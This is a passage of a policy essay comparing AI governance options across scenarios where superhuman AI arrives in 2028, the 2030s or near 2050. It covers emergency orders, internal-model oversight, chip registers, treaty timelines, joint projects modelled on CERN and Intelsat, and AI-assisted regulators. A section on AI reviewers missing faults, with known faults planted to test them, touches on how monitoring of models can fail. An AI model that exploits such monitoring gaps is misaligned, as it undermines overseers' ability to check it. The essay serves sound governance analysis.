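Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. If it accelerates, governments will mostly have to use what they already have, which is the EU's model rules, the three American state laws, China's registration system and the auditors promised under the White House accord. A US federal law is still possible. At California's pace, a bill that Congress took up in January 2027 would impose its first duties in December 2028. A treaty with inspections would take too long at any pace seen so far.

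Much of the governance would have to come from emergency orders and agreements among developers. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 took effect within hours, faster than any statute could. Slowing development would also help. If superhuman AI were postponed from January 2028 to January 2029, every latest start date would be a year later, and the federal law in the example would arrive a month early. Researchers might support a slowdown, though President Trump does not. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

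Governments on this path should start with the models that companies use internally. A superhuman AI researcher would do its most consequential work before anyone released it, and pre-release review would miss that work. California already requires confidential assessments of internal use, which an inspector with access could check. Security should come next, because Lifland and colleagues expect China could probably steal the method for training such a model, and perhaps its weights. A slowdown would achieve little after such a theft. Officials also need a clear legal power to halt a training run, so they don't have to improvise with export controls.

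Mowshowitz thinks any plan that needs more time than this is a bad one, but a plan with no fallback if nothing dramatic happens in 2027 is also bad. Oversight of internal models, better security and a power to halt training would all still be useful in 2035.

### Superhuman AI in the 2030s

If advanced AI arrives around 2035, the United States could by then have a federal regulator, most large economies could require testing, and a treaty like the Montreal Protocol could be in place. An international agency could also exist, but its founding treaty would have to include inspection rights. If those rights took as long to establish as nuclear inspection rights did, they would come too late.

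A treaty that moved at the Montreal Protocol's pace would have to start by January 2029, when the next US president takes office. Trump has rejected global rules, so other governments would have to do most of the preparation before then. They could agree on definitions and try out inspections on their own data centres, and a new president could join talks already well advanced.

A register of AI chips should come early on this path, before companies have resold several generations of them, and so should national laws that let safety institutes demand access to models. Until the treaty took effect, countries would rely on export controls and interim national rules, and their safety institutes would accept one another's test results.

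Decisions made in the next few years may matter most on this path. If AI arrives in 2028, it is already too late for most of these decisions, and if it arrives in 2050, governments have time to correct their mistakes.

### Superhuman AI near 2050

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt it even when the technology improves quickly. If they are right, even an institution that takes as long to build as the nuclear inspection system did could be ready by 2050, provided governments start by 2033. But governments might not act without a crisis, and any institution they build has to last.

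Regulation that relies on counting chips would probably fail long before 2050. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and training efficiency improves by 50% a year, half the gain of the slowest estimate for the EU's threshold. By 2050 the same ability would need about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which three of today's H100 chips could supply in 90 days. Inspectors could not find every group of three chips, so regulators would have to rely more on protections that work regardless of who has the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software.

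The case for waiting is strongest here, since legislators could learn from the European and American laws before copying them. But a model could help someone build a biological weapon many years before any model surpassed human experts at everything, so compulsory testing for that ability would still be urgent. Apart from requiring these tests, governments should first build the capacity to revise rules, by collecting incident reports, paying for independent testers and scheduling compulsory reviews.

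### A joint project to build advanced AI

Governments could also build advanced AI together instead of supervising companies that compete to build it. Members of a joint project would have less reason to race one another, and one body could decide when to stop.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took just under five years from the first proposal in December 1949 to its founding in September 1954. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and its convention requires it to publish its results. Open publication suits research on AI safety, which is more useful when everyone can read it, but would be dangerous for research on more capable models. CERN spends well under $2 billion a year, a tiny fraction of what the largest cloud companies invest. A CERN for AI could afford to study frontier models but not to compete with the companies that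 make them, unless governments took over the companies' computers.

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, more closely resembles a project that would develop AI itself. In July 1961 President Kennedy invited other countries to take part, and the founders signed interim agreements in August 1964. Countries voted roughly in proportion to their investment. The United States began with 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed support from others. The interim agreements provided for negotiations on permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped any member's share of the vote at 40%. This arrangement let the United States start quickly on favourable terms while giving its partners a set time to renegotiate them. Forethought, a British research group, has studied Intelsat as a possible model for AI.

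The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival system in 1971. A second satellite network did little harm, but a Chinese AI project competing with an American-led one would recreate the race between governments. A single global project would avoid that race, but nobody outside it could check its power or offer an alternative if its safety methods were wrong. It would also be an exceptional target for spies. At Intelsat's pace, a project meant for 2028 had to start by December 2024, and one meant for 2035 can start as late as December 2031. The companies may be much less willing to hand over their models by then. A joint laboratory for safety research would be an easier first step on any of the three paths.

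### Regulators that use AI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress within a few years. They imagine the century up to 2025 happening in ten years, with people thinking and negotiating no faster than usual. In that scenario, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. They expect new weapons and new ways to seize political power in quick succession, and they doubt that people can leave all the hard decisions to future AI, since some will be irreversible before it can help.

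Lead times would then matter even more. Suppose technology moves k times as fast as it does today, and AI makes institutions s times as fast. A rule that now takes T to put in place would fall as far behind as one that takes T × k ÷ s does today. With k at 10 and s at 2, the EU's 38 months would be equivalent to almost 16 years. It may be hard to raise s. If drafting and analysis take half of a rule's lead time, and consultation and votes take the other half, even instant drafting and analysis would only double the speed. AI would barely speed up the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, because most of the delay is a notice period written into the treaty.

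AI could still do much of regulators' work. In 2025 the British government tested an AI tool called Consult on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and the tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. AI could also make thousands of attempts to get past a model's safeguards. If it did four-fifths of the review work, reviewing three laboratories' models at Google's recent pace could take about 15 people instead of about 70. But METR's November trial suggested that AI is better at running tests than at inventing them.

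The best model for testing may also belong to the company under review, or share weaknesses with the model being tested. If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% of faults get past both. If one reviewer cannot detect half of the faults that the other misses, at least 5% get past both. A regulator should therefore use models from several developers and plant known faults to see whether the reviewers find them.

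Automated enforcement is riskier. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt system wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients because it averaged their yearly income instead of checking what they had earned each fortnight. The method was simple arithmetic, and officials kept using it despite complaints. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a few companies to watch, so people could review every serious finding before acting on it, which would not be possible under a treaty that required monitoring millions of computer users. Xavier argues that public bodies benefit from AI only if they also change their routines, assign responsibility for decisions and give staff the means to override the system.

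### Institutions designed in haste

Urgency can also leave people with bad institutions they cannot remove. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within 45 days of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates offer little protection when legislators routinely renew powers. If they renew a one-year power nine times out of ten, it lasts ten years on average.

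International institutions are even harder to change. In 1945, delegates in San Francisco settled the UN Charter in two months, working from a draft by the great powers. They gave five countries a permanent veto, which each can use to block any amendment. The Charter put a review conference on the agenda for 1955, and members agreed in principle to hold one but never did. MIRI's proposed treaty would give the United States and China a similar position, with no end date.

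AI could make such arrangements even more durable, because a government that enforced its rules with AI would depend less on officials and soldiers who might refuse to obey. Companies could entrench themselves as well. The 350 experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in 2026 named regulatory capture among their main concerns and feared that AI laboratories would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

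Waiting could also have permanent results, because if governments build nothing, the first company or country to develop superhuman AI may set terms that nobody can change later. Governments can act more hastily on measures that are easy to undo. They can lift an order to halt a training run the next day, and a duty to report incidents does little damage if it turns out to be unnecessary. A worldwide monopoly on advanced AI would be much harder to dismantle, so its founders should begin with temporary terms, as Intelsat's did, and let the arrangement lapse unless members agree on new ones.
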